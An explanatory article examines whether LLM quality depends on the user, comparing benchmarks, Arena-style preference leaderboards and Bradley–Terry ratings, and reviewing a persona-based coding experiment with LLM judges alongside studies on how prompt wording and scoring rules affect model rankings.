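# Does model quality depend on how users frame tasks? Benchmark scores and user preferences compared

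## What does it mean to say that a model's quality depends on its user?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request, or prompt. People who build, buy or study LLMs compare them mainly by using benchmarks and preference leaderboards. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which testers give in the same form to every model. A preference leaderboard ranks models by the votes of people who read replies from two models and pick the one they like better. Both methods usually produce a single list, best model first. But users bring their own tasks, word them in their own way and want different things from a reply, so the top model may not be the best one for a given person.

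How often that happens is an empirical question. But people use "quality depends on the user" to make several claims, some much stronger than others, and a result that supports one may be irrelevant to another.

### Scores and votes

Coding benchmarks are the simplest example of this scoring. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are collections of short programming problems with automatic tests. A tester gives the model the text of a problem, runs the program it writes, and counts the problem as solved if the program passes the tests. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved at the first attempt. The designers decide in advance what the model will receive and what will count as a good answer, and users play no part in the score. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) credits this approach with giving a standard, repeatable basis for comparison, but notes that the results are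 sensitive to the choice of tasks and do not easily capture qualities such as helpfulness.

The best-known preference leaderboard started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena at the research organisation LMSYS and later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* covers how it counts votes, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) clearly describes how it collects them. A visitor types any prompt and sees two replies side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing a button to vote that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. The platform picks the pair and changes how often each model appears as models are added and retired. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking excludes votes cast after the names appear and votes from a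 separate mode in which visitors choose the two models themselves.

Blind voting keeps a model's reputation from influencing the judgement, but it standardises very little else, since each visitor chooses both the task and the standard for judging the answers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the method and a plan to release 100,000 votes for other researchers to study.

Each vote is a pairwise comparison, and a model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Raw win rates can mislead, because a mediocre model that has met only poor opponents will look strong. Arena therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method similar to the Elo ratings of chess players, which gives every model one strength score. If model A has the score a and model B the score b, then, leaving ties aside,

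P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where exp(a) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. Take a = 1.2 and b = 0.4. Then exp(a) is about 3.32 and exp(b) about 1.49, and A should win 3.32 / 4.81, or 69%, of its comparisons with B. Only the gap of 0.8 matters: scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same 69%, and equal scores give 50%. The formula also yields predictions for pairs that nobody has compared. If a model C lies another 0.8 below B, A should beat C 83% of the time. To build the leaderboard, software searches for the set of scores that makes the votes actually cast as probable as possible, and then sorts the models by score.

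The formula has no term for the voter. Haghtalab and colleagues regard this as its main conceptual flaw, since it amounts to assuming that all the votes come from one generic person. In the example above, 31% of votes go against A, and the formula treats them as random variation around a shared verdict. The margins of error on a leaderboard measure the same random variation. In the sample output for *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1,124 points (95% confidence interval 1,118 to 1,131) and OpenAI's o3 has 1,079 (1,073 to 1,086). Gemini's lead in those votes is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the intervals don't show whether programmers, students and novelists all preferred it.

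Researchers measure how closely a benchmark's ranking of models agrees with a leaderboard's by computing a rank correlation, a number from −1 (exactly opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Kendall's version counts the pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Five models make ten pairs, so if two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, the result is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Spearman's version, which uses the differences in rank, gives 0.9. Two rankings can therefore have a correlation close to 1 and still disagree about which model is best, which may be all that matters to someone choosing one model.

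### Three claims

The weak claim is that a model's results vary with the user. A person who writes vague requests may get worse help from the same model than a person who writes precise ones. To support this claim, an experimenter needs to test one model on one set of underlying tasks with several users or several task framings (the wording, context, constraints and stated needs in a user's request). The results then have to differ by more than they do when the same prompts are rerun. Even a large difference may not change how models rank against each other, because novices could score ten points lower than experts with every model.

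The middle claim is that there is a ranking reversal, in which model X is better for one user and model Y is better for another. Evidence for it has to compare at least two models across at least two users or groups, and show that the better model differs between them. If a model wins 80% of comparisons among developers and 55% among novices, its lead is smaller among novices, but the ranking has not reversed because the same model is better for both groups.

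Suppose instead that X beats Y in 70% of developers' comparisons and 30% of novices', and that developers cast 800 of the 1,000 votes.

| Voters | Votes | Votes for X | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 800 | 560 | 70% |
| Novices | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 620 | 62% |

X would rank first on the leaderboard, with a Bradley–Terry lead of about 0.49. Among developers alone its lead would be 0.85, but among novices Y would lead by the same amount. A novice who followed the overall ranking would therefore pick the model that novices like less. The ranking also depends on who votes. With equal numbers of developers and novices, the two models would tie at 50%, and with 80% novices, X would drop to 38%.

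Collecting more votes makes the 62% more precise but doesn't show whether users differ in which model they prefer. The margin of error is about three percentage points with 1,000 votes and about 0.3 with 100,000, but the total would be the same as in the table if every voter, developer or novice, had a 62% chance of choosing X. To separate preference heterogeneity, meaning real differences between users in which model they prefer, from random variation, an analyst needs either several votes from the same person or some information about who cast each vote.

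The strong claim is that model quality never exists independently of users, so "which model is better?" has no answer until someone specifies the user. The claim requires ranking reversals, but they are far from enough to establish it. Developers and novices might rank models X and Y differently because of tone and length, even if one model gives everyone more correct answers. In its bluntest form, the claim would be false if all users ranked even one pair of models the same way on all tasks and by all criteria, as they may well do with a current model and a very old one. Defending the claim would require showing that users' preferences have no common component once random variation is removed. Haghtalab and colleagues come close to the strong claim when they write that there may be "no single ground-truth scalar" quality behind society's preferences. Their position is more careful, though,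 because one number can fail to summarise conflicting tastes even if some comparisons come out the same for everyone.

### Asking and judging

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (April 2026) conclude in *From Feelings to Metrics* that model quality depends both on what a benchmark measures and "on how users frame tasks and judge responses". They study vibe-testing, the informal practice of trying models on one's own prompts and judging the replies by one's own criteria. They drew up two lists from a survey and a collection of 40 public model comparisons. The first covers what people ask: the type and scope of the task, the real-world setting, the audience, how much the prompt leaves unspecified, how tight the constraints are and what reference material comes with it. The second covers how people judge the replies, and includes correctness, clarity, mental effort, tone, fit with the user's way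 of working, handling of ambiguity and trustworthiness.

One of their examples comes from Tom's Guide, where a reviewer had two models explain a concept to a non-technical audience in terms of cooking. The cooking theme and the audience are part of how the reviewer framed the task, while praise for a reply as intuitive or methodical is part of how the reviewer judged the results. Another reader could agree that both replies are correct and prefer the one the reviewer didn't.

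Two readers can give the same replies identical marks and still prefer different models, because they weight the marks differently. Suppose a developer and a novice both give X's reply 9 out of 10 for brevity and 4 for explanation, and Y's reply 5 and 8. The developer cares three times as much about brevity as about explanation, so X gets a weighted average of 7.75 and Y gets 5.75. The novice has the opposite weights, so X gets 5.25 and Y gets 7.25.

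A benchmark fixes both the prompts and how replies are judged. On Arena both vary, because voters write their own prompts. The gap between 70% and 30% in the table could arise because novices ask for things that Y does better, or because they ask for much the same things as developers but value other qualities in the reply. An experimenter can find out which by showing novices the replies to the developers' prompts. If X still wins only 30%, the groups judge replies differently. If X's share rises to 70%, the difference comes from their prompts. Separate leaderboards for each kind of task would address differences in prompts but would not help two people who send the same prompt and want different replies.

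The experiment by Itzhak and colleagues bears on the middle claim. In it, language models rewrote coding problems for invented users and judged the replies on those users' behalf. The experiment could hardly support the strong claim, because when only one of two programs passes the tests, the scoring rule picks that program regardless of the user. Their survey also suggests that people's standards overlap a good deal. Of 51 respondents, most of them technical, 92% listed correctness among their criteria, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their workflow. The sample is small and the respondents were volunteers from social media, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

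### Product quality and quality in use

Software engineers debated a version of this question long before language models. Bevan (1997), in *NPL Usability Services*, called it misleading to treat quality as an attribute of a product, since the attributes a product needs depend on how people use it. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC took a less radical position and distinguished two kinds of quality. In the final draft of standard 9126-1, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2000), external quality is what testers typically measure by running the software in a simulated environment with simulated data, which also describes a benchmark fairly well. Quality in use is the user's view of quality, and is about how far people can reach their goals in a particular setting, "rather than measuring the properties of the software itself".

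The successor, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2011), lists eight characteristics of product quality, among them reliability, security and functional suitability. It defines quality in use as how well particular people in a particular setting can meet their needs with the product. Its measures include effectiveness, efficiency, satisfaction and freedom from risk. The software, hardware, tasks, social environment and users all contribute to that outcome. An example in both texts shows that what counts as the system can depend on the user. For the flight crew of an aircraft with computerised controls, the system consists of the airframe and the control system, while for the passengers it also includes the crew.

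ISO and IEC have since revised the details but kept the distinction. Quality in use has had its own standard since ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), in which a change in the context of use also changes the effect on the people concerned. In a draft vocabulary, ISO/IEC (2026), a context of use combines users, goals and tasks, resources and environment. ISO is also drafting a standard for AI systems that covers both product quality and quality in use.

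In these terms, a benchmark score is evidence about the product, and the weak and middle claims are about quality in use. A leaderboard vote falls between the two. It records one person's satisfaction on reading a reply, which is only part of quality in use. Effectiveness, another part, would include whether code in the reply still worked a week later, and the voter may never have run it. The standards also give a reason to doubt the strong claim. In 2000, ISO/IEC treated good external behaviour as a precondition of quality in use, and a program that crashes serves no user well.

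Someone who believes that quality is independent of the user can include the user's needs in the task description. Anyone can test any model against the standard "Explains recursion correctly to a beginner in under 100 words", and whether the model meets it doesn't depend on who is asking. This reply works as long as users can state what they need, but ISO/IEC listed reasons why they often cannot: people may be unaware of their real needs, needs change after people have stated them, and a developer of off-the-shelf software may have no way to consult every type of user. The ISO/IEC draft vocabulary calls a real but unstated need an "implied need" and adds that some of these needs become apparent only when people use the software under particular conditions.

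## Does the preferred model change when a task is rewritten for a particular user?

A typical benchmark problem describes a task but not the person who wants it done. Itzhak and colleagues tested whether this omission matters by rewriting coding problems for invented users. In comparisons made for a beginner, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o 9% of the time when both models answered the original problems, and 94% of the time when they answered versions written for the beginner.

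A change of that size could reflect the beginner's taste, but the models' default writing styles, the much longer prompts and the choice of judges may also have contributed.

### How people test models for themselves

In the survey that preceded the experiment, about half of the respondents were AI or machine-learning experts, 92% used AI tools every day, and 82% had vibe-tested a model. Of those who answered the question, 86% said a model had at some point felt much better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested. But when asked how closely their own impressions matched the published scores, half chose 5 or 6 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very closely), and nobody chose 1.

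The 86% figure is evidence of a gap between scores and experience, but it doesn't show that users disagree with each other. If everyone had found the same model worse than its scores, a better benchmark might fix the problem for everyone. Another question gives slightly more support for individual differences. Asked which qualities benchmarks fail to measure well, respondents most often chose fit with their own workflow (61%) and style, tone or personality (41%), and people plausibly differ on both.

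Their testing methods vary too. About three quarters try tasks from their own work, 65% compare different models' replies, 45% give deliberately vague instructions to see how a model responds, and 39% run the same prompt again to check whether the answer is stable. Only 10% have a consistent set of test prompts, while 51% improvise. Two people may therefore judge the same new model using very different tests, and one person may do the same when judging two models released months apart.

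The 40 public comparisons are 20 YouTube reviews, 10 Reddit threads and 10 blog posts or news articles. Each names a model, describes at least one concrete test and includes a personal judgement. Two language models extracted and labelled the tests. The researchers then checked the results by hand and merged overlapping criteria. They picked the sources for variety, so the collection shows what kinds of things people look at, but not how common each is.

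Itzhak and colleagues used this material and the survey to list seven dimensions of how users ask and eleven of how they judge the replies. The judging dimensions include workflow fit (whether the user can put the reply straight to use), cognitive load (how tiring the reply is to follow), and anthropomorphism (whether the exchange feels human or robotic).

### From a description to a verdict

The researchers then automated the practice with software that starts from a persona, a written description of a type of user. They wrote four personas by hand. The Beginner Student is an undergraduate who uses a little Python for statistics courses and needs clear, well-explained code. The Intermediate Learner debugs and builds small projects, and cares most about a correct solution with some explanation. The AI Researcher wants efficient code that is easy to modify and trace. The Advanced Developer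 wants efficient solutions, little guidance and short replies.

Each persona also has a weight from 1 to 5 for each of seven qualities of a reply: clarity, tone, workflow fit, cognitive load, anthropomorphism, context awareness (whether the reply respects the task's context and constraints) and persona consistency (whether it suits the user's role). Only three weights differ between personas. The Beginner's weights are 5 for clarity, 5 for anthropomorphism and 2 for workflow fit, while the Advanced Developer's are 3, 1 and 5. The researchers fixed the weights before running the experiment and did not tune them.

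Next, a language model proposes two or three edits for each part of the persona, such as asking for a concise answer or stressing efficiency. The software picks a combination of these edits, and the model rewrites the benchmark problem in the first person to match. This personalised prompt should pose the same underlying task in that user's way. In a separate request, a language model checks that the goal and the correct solution have not changed. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote two personalised prompts per problem for each persona.

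One MBPP+ problem, stated in one 18-word sentence, is to write a Python function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. In the Beginner's version, which runs to about 180 words, the user mentions a statistics course and asks for readable code in pieces that fit a notebook, an explanation before each piece, a recap and a few small experiments to try afterwards. In the Advanced Developer's version, the function is for a production service where speed matters, and the user wants only the code and a very brief note on the idea behind it and the computing resources it uses.

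Both models answer, and software runs the benchmark's tests on their programs. A language model acting as a judge (an LLM judge) then compares the two replies from the persona's point of view. For each of the seven qualities, it picks a winner or declares a tie, and gives a confidence score. LLM judges can favour a reply because it appears first or second, so the judge sees every pair in both orders, and any conflict between the two verdicts is resolved using its confidence scores. If only one program passes the tests, that model wins. Otherwise, the winner depends on the judge's verdicts and the persona's weights for each quality.

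Suppose both programs pass, and model X wins on clarity, anthropomorphism and context awareness while Y wins on the other four qualities. If each quality gets as many votes as its weight, X receives 14 of the Beginner's 22 votes but only 8 of the Advanced Developer's 19.

The experiment compared four pairs of models: GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B (a small OpenAI model that anyone can download), Google's Gemini 3 Pro with its much smaller Gemma 3 4B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-14B. The first model in each pair is newer or larger, so one would expect it to be stronger. The researchers drew 100 problems from each of MBPP+ and HumanEval+, but ran only the two GPT-5.1 pairs on HumanEval+ because of cost. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B judged all four pairs, and GPT-5.1 also judged the two pairs that included it.

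Any rewording can affect a model's answer, so the researchers also tested neutral paraphrases as a control. These change the wording but add nothing about the user. One puts "Perform the following task:" before the problem.

### What the rewriting changed

The figures below are the first model's win rates on MBPP+. Ties were rare, so a figure below 50% generally means the other model won more often.

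| Model pair | Prompt | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 v. GPT-4o | Original | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
| | Neutral paraphrase | 8% | 19% | 70% | 95% |
| | Personalised | 94% | 77% | 97% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 v. GPT-OSS-20B | Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| | Neutral paraphrase | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
| | Personalised | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro v. Gemma 3 4B | Original | 48% | 53% | 48% | 66% |
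| | Neutral paraphrase | 44% | 45% | 48% | 69% |
| | Personalised | 93% | 90% | 97% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B v. Qwen3-14B | Original | 54% | 62% | 53% | 38% |
| | Neutral paraphrase | 54% | 59% | 55% | 40% |
| | Personalised | 54% | 67% | 62% | 54% |

Neutral paraphrases moved the win rate by three percentage points on average and never by more than eight. Personalised prompts moved it by 34 points on average, so ordinary rewording doesn't explain the effect. The Qwen models were the exception, with shifts between 0 and 16 points. The two models are closely related, and the judges agreed least often about them, in 64% of cases compared with 82% to 85% for the other pairs.

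The preferred model changed in seven of the 16 combinations of model pair and persona. In two of the seven, both involving Gemini, the models were level on the original prompts. The main results also count each judge's vote separately, although three votes on the same two replies are hardly independent. When the votes are combined into one majority verdict per comparison, only three reversals remain statistically clear. In these, GPT-5.1 overtakes GPT-4o for the Beginner and the Intermediate Learner, and GPT-OSS-20B for the Beginner. All three also appear on HumanEval+, where GPT-5.1's win rate for the Beginner rises from 13% to 90% against GPT-4o and from 3% to 60% against GPT-OSS-20B.

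The "Original" rows show LLM judges' preferences, not benchmark scores. In the two GPT-5.1 pairs, both models passed the tests on about 93% or 94% of the original problems, so the benchmark barely separates them. The 3% and 9% come from judges choosing between programs that mostly work. The experiment therefore shows that a preference formed on benchmark prompts can disappear once the prompts include what the user wants, but it doesn't show users overturning a benchmark's ranking.

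Rewriting the prompts for particular users mostly brought the four personas closer to agreement about which model was better, which is surprising for a study about differences between users. The stronger model led in eight of the 16 combinations on the original prompts and in 15 on the personalised ones.

That result depends partly on the judges. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B were both on the panel that judged their own comparison. When Itzhak and colleagues excluded those two models' votes, leaving only Qwen3-14B's, GPT-5.1 still won 72% of the personalised comparisons for the Beginner, but only 20% for the Researcher. For the Advanced Developer, its win rate fell from 88% on the original prompts to 40% on the personalised ones, so it lost its lead when the prompts were rewritten.

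GPT-5.1 also wrote the prompts that it then answered. When Qwen3-32B wrote them instead and GPT-5.1 was not a judge, GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B for the Beginner rose only from 4% to 40%, so the preference did not reverse. The researchers suggest that the missing judge was the likely reason, but it can't be the whole reason. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1's win rate averaged 77% across the three judges and was 72% with Qwen3-14B alone. Even if GPT-5.1 had voted for itself every time, the other two judges would have averaged about 65%. The remaining gap of about 25 points probably comes from differences between the prompts the two models wrote for the same persona.

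### Different tastes or unstated needs?

Itzhak and colleagues attribute the reversals to personalising both the prompt and the judging. Their data make it possible to partly separate the two effects.

With the original prompts, the models received the same text for every persona, so any difference between personas comes from the judging. GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons when the judges took the Beginner's point of view and in 91% when they took the Advanced Developer's. The ranking therefore reversed between these two users, at least as LLM judges imagine them.

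The personas' different weights explain little of this. With equal weights for all seven qualities, the two figures are 4% and 91%. The judges must therefore have reached different verdicts on the qualities themselves. That makes sense for clarity, for example, since an explanation that is clear to a developer may confuse a beginner.

The researchers read some of the replies and found that GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers focused on the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long, tutor-like ones. The original prompts don't specify either style, so each model uses its default, and each persona prefers the model whose default it likes. When the Beginner's prompt includes a request for explanations, GPT-5.1 provides them and is no longer at a disadvantage. Against GPT-4o, rewriting the prompts shrinks the gap between GPT-5.1's best and worst persona from 79 points to 20, and GPT-5.1 wins for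 all four personas.

The personas largely stopped disagreeing about GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o once each had stated its wishes. Lasting differences in taste should have kept them disagreeing, so this suggests that the original disagreement was mostly about needs that the prompt left out. A beginner who finds GPT-5.1 too terse might then do better to ask it for explanations than to switch to GPT-4o.

The pairing with GPT-OSS-20B fits this account less well. After the rewriting, the full panel's figures still range from 43% to 77%, and those from Qwen3-14B alone range from 20% to 72%, with the two less experienced personas favoring GPT-5.1 and the two experts favoring GPT-OSS-20B. This may be because GPT-OSS-20B drops its tutoring style, which had counted against it, when an expert asks it to. But the evidence for a lasting difference depends heavily on one small judge.

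A cleaner test would include a judge with no persona, but every judge in the study takes some persona's point of view, on original and personalised prompts alike. The researchers also did not have judges with one persona assess replies to another persona's prompts, such as the Beginner's prompts judged from the Advanced Developer's point of view. It is therefore unclear from these data whether GPT-5.1's replies to the longer prompts are better by a general standard or only by the persona's. The prompt may also affect the judging directly. If the LLM judges read it alongside the replies, as the human annotators in a later check did, a personalised prompt gives them a list of requirements to check the replies against.

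Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) came closer to separating the two influences in *Contextualized Evaluations*. They took questions such as "Is coffee good for you?", where a good answer depends on facts the user hasn't given. For each question, language models generated follow-up questions and answers, for example that the user has hypertension. Neither the models nor the judges saw this context in the first condition, only the judges saw it in the second, and both saw it in the third. The table gives the results for GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash; the remaining comparisons were ties.

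| Who saw the context | Human judges: GPT-4o wins | Human judges: Gemini wins | LLM judges: GPT-4o wins | LLM judges: Gemini wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 39% | 53% |
| Judges only | 41% | 51% | 54% | 46% |
| Models and judges | 53% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

When only the judges saw the context, the human verdicts on this pair hardly changed, but the LLM judges switched to GPT-4o. Across all three model pairs that Malaviya and colleagues tested, giving context only to the judges never changed which model the human judges preferred. It changed the LLM judges' preference in every pair, although in one of them the models had been practically level. When the models saw the context as well, the human preference switched in two of the three pairs.

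These results cast doubt on the 88-point gap between personas as an estimate of how much real users would disagree about the same replies. They are more consistent with the effect of rewriting, because people also changed their verdicts when the models knew more about the user. The human figures are imprecise because each is based on at most 100 questions, and the judges were rating on behalf of an imagined user. The added context also consisted of particular facts and wishes, whereas Itzhak and colleagues used whole personas.

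### Longer prompts and changed tasks

Since the Beginner's sample prompt is ten times as long as the original, length itself might help GPT-5.1. To test this, Itzhak and colleagues made versions that add only one to three words suited to the persona. "Write a function" becomes "Write a simple function" for the Beginner and "Write an efficient function" for the Advanced Developer. These versions are mostly shorter than the neutral paraphrases.

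Against GPT-OSS-20B, the added words raised GPT-5.1's win rate from 3% to 16% for the Beginner and lowered it from 91% to 84% for the Advanced Developer. The neutral paraphrases gave 6% and 93%, so a word or two about the user has some effect, and length can't be the only cause. But the added words produce only about a fifth of the full shift, and they don't change the winner for either user. The rest depends on the context, constraints and style requests in the long versions. Because the long versions add these together, the experiment can't show which matters most.

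Beginners probably don't write prompts like the long ones. Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches*, studied novice programmers who had to solve tasks by describing them to a code-writing model. The students' most common mistake was leaving out key details, partly because they relied on the model to fill them in. Those details concerned the computation, and students may be better at saying what sort of explanation they want. But a real beginner's prompt may be closer to "Write a simple function" than to 180 words of instructions, and with the short version GPT-5.1 still lost about 84% of the time.

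Rewriting the tasks also shifted preferences in a small test based on real people's writing. Itzhak and colleagues built one profile from a beginner's posts in a Reddit forum for Python learners and another from the YouTube channel Fireship, which covers advanced coding. On 25 problems, GPT-5.1's win rate over GPT-OSS-20B rose from 4% to 68% for the Reddit profile, much as it had for the invented Beginner. For the Fireship profile it rose from 28% to 53%, whereas it had fallen from 91% to 58% for the invented Advanced Developer. The researchers attributed the low starting rate for Fireship to the channel's preference for simple, tutorial-style explanations. Expertise was evidently a poor guide to which replies would suit a user's profile.

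Personalised prompts can also change how many programs pass the tests. The researchers recalculated the win rates, counting every problem that both models solved as a tie. GPT-5.1's win rate over GPT-4o for the Beginner then rises from 2% to 15%. That accounts for 13 points of the original 85-point shift, so the other 72 must come from problems that both models solved, where the judges were comparing explanations and style. For the Researcher, 28 of the 34 points come from problems that at least one model failed. The researchers suggest that problems both models solved mostly don't drive the shifts, which on these figures is true for the Researcher but not for the Beginner.

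Some of those failures may occur only because the benchmark tests programs against the original task. The original one-bit problem asks for just a true-or-false answer, but the Researcher's version also asks the function to return a small dictionary of intermediate values. A program that did what the Researcher asked could therefore fail the tests, while one that ignored the extra request passed. Because correctness comes first, the model that ignored the extra request would win.

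To estimate how often the rewriting altered the task, Itzhak and colleagues counted the problems that a model solved in both the original and the personalised form. The share was about 87% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They treat this as a lower bound on the share of tasks left unchanged, since added constraints or a new output format can cause a failure even if the task is the same. They inspected 20 failures by hand and judged the task to be the same in all of them. It is debatable, though, whether a problem that asks for an extra return value is still the same task, and a fixed set of tests can't allow for the extra value.

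The researchers also report results in which correctness plays no part in choosing the winner, but this check deserves no weight for now. All 48 win rates are identical to those in the main results, which is hard to believe because, for some personalised prompts, at least one program failed on a third or more of the problems. The paper may print the same numbers twice.

### Would people reach the same verdicts?

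The LLM judges agreed with each other 78% of the time on average, but shared tendencies could explain this. Itzhak and colleagues therefore asked six graduate students to judge replies from the point of view of a novice or an advanced developer. Each student made 12 comparisons in about an hour, drawn from a pool of 24 with original prompts and eight with personalised ones. The pool excluded very long replies and cases on which the LLM judges had disagreed too much, so the comparisons were easier than those in the main experiment.

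| Agreement on the better reply | Original prompts | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Between LLM judges | 91% | 100% |
| Between people | 94% | 40% |
| Between people and LLM judges | 89.5% | 50% |

On the original prompts, people and LLM judges nearly always chose the same reply. They agreed less on the separate qualities. Across all seven qualities, two judges, whether human or LLM, gave the same answer 57% of the time, or 79% excluding ties. Agreement was lowest on anthropomorphism, at 39%, although the Beginner's profile weights it as heavily as clarity.

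On the personalised prompts, annotators agreed with each other no more often than they would by chance. They described the work as difficult and exhausting. Several said they had skimmed long replies and relied on rules of thumb. They also found it hard to tell whether a reply met technical requests they didn't share or fully understand. Itzhak and colleagues therefore regard the eight comparisons as noisy and inconclusive rather than as evidence against the LLM judges, but concede that the difficulty of the task doesn't rule out systematic bias in the judges.

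Their explanation is reasonable, and eight comparisons would be too few to refute anything. But the reversals depend on the personalised prompts, where human judgments don't back up the results. The difficulty may also be part of what the study set out to measure. If graduate students skim a long reply, a real beginner may skim it too and get less from it, while fatigue doesn't affect an LLM judge in that way. Even on the original prompts, where agreement was good, both the people and the models were estimating someone else's preferences.

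Other studies offer mixed support for giving LLM judges user profiles. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science graduate students made 419 judgements about which of two replies was more useful and better suited to a given profile. An LLM judge agreed with their majority 90% of the time. This much larger sample of personalised replies is evidence that people and LLM judges can agree about them, but these annotators were also judging on behalf of other users. Giving a judge a persona doesn't always help. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) reports mostly positive or neutral effects on ratings of search results for one set of queries, and weaker, less consistent gains for another.

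He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators and tried to predict each annotator's choices. Predictions improved most when the judge was given examples of the annotator's earlier choices and spoken reasons for them. The best set-up was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than a judge given no information about the individual. The judges in the coding experiment had no such record of a real user. For each of the four main personas, they had a few sentences of description and a list of preferences that that experiment's researchers had written.

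## Does rewording a question change which model scores best?

Neutral paraphrases barely changed the win rates in the coding experiment. Until about 2024, however, many researchers believed that small changes in a prompt's wording or layout could change how models ranked on a benchmark. If that were generally true, two users could have different "best" models just because they phrased the same request differently, regardless of their needs or preferences.

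Changing a benchmark's wording, the order of its answer options or the way answers are selected can change how models rank. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) reports that minor changes to multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, moved models up to eight places in the rankings. These changes included reordering the options and using a different method to select the model's answer. For *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write about 175 versions of the instructions for each of 15 tasks from BIG-bench Hard. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 with one version and ninth with another.

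Those two versions are the worst case among roughly 15,000 possible pairs for that task, and each score came from only 100 questions. Across all the versions, the rankings agreed moderately or strongly on the BIG-bench Hard tasks, but only weakly on ten simpler language tasks. On BIG-bench, a reply counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly.

### How a scoring rule can miss a correct answer

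In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether strict scoring was creating much of the apparent sensitivity to wording. They gave seven models (four small open and three commercial) questions from six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates, the fixed text around the question, for each benchmark. For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the templates differ in their instructions, option labels and requested answer format. One labels the options A to D and asks the model to write "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. Another numbers the options and ends with "Response:".

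The usual scoring software for such questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and counts the most probable one as the answer, without checking a full reply. But a model that is about to write "I have chosen option B" puts most of its probability on the word "I". Little is left for the options, and the most probable of them may not be the answer the model would have given. On NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about stories, the software counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the reference answer is "50 years". In both cases a model can lose marks for a correct answer, and how many it loses can depend on the template.

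Hua and colleagues compared this kind of scoring with scoring by an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge read the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer. This was much narrower than an LLM judge's task in the coding experiment, because it didn't involve stating a preference or adopting anyone's point of view. The table gives the average correlation between the rankings that different templates produced.

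| Benchmark | Usual scoring, four open models | LLM judge, same four models | LLM judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The most extreme case was Gemma-2, a small Google model. With the usual scoring, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25%, the level expected from guessing, to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points with the usual scoring and half a point with the LLM judge. Scores for two older models also became much steadier under the judge, so the improvement isn't simply due to newer models coping better with varied wording. Good scoring doesn't require a judge, however. On MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the usual software already recognises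 equivalent expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method.

Three students marked 3,600 of the replies by hand, and overall their verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. Wording still matters for individual questions. By the students' marks, a model was right with some templates and wrong with others on 27% of the questions. Accuracy over a whole benchmark can still stay steady, because gains on some questions largely offset losses on others.

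*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording an LLM judge's instructions can also change how the models rank.

### Why a wider range of models makes a ranking look steadier

On GPQA Diamond, better scoring raised the rank correlation for the four open models only to 0.50. Adding the three commercial models raised it to 0.90, but this doesn't mean the order of the four open models became more reliable.

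The reason lies in the formula for Spearman's rank correlation. For n models, leaving ties aside,

ρ = 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1))

where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. If two neighbours swap places, each moves by one rank and S is 2. With four models, that swap lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.80. With seven models, it lowers it only to 0.96.

A correlation of 0.50 among four models corresponds to an S of about 5. This is a lot of disagreement, since swapping the top two models and also the bottom two would give an S of only 4. If three much stronger models joined and always took the top three places in the same order, S would stay the same but n would rise to 7. The correlation would then be 1 − 30/336, or 0.91, which is almost exactly what Hua and colleagues report for all seven models. The four small models would trade places as often as before, but the formula would give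 those swaps less weight.

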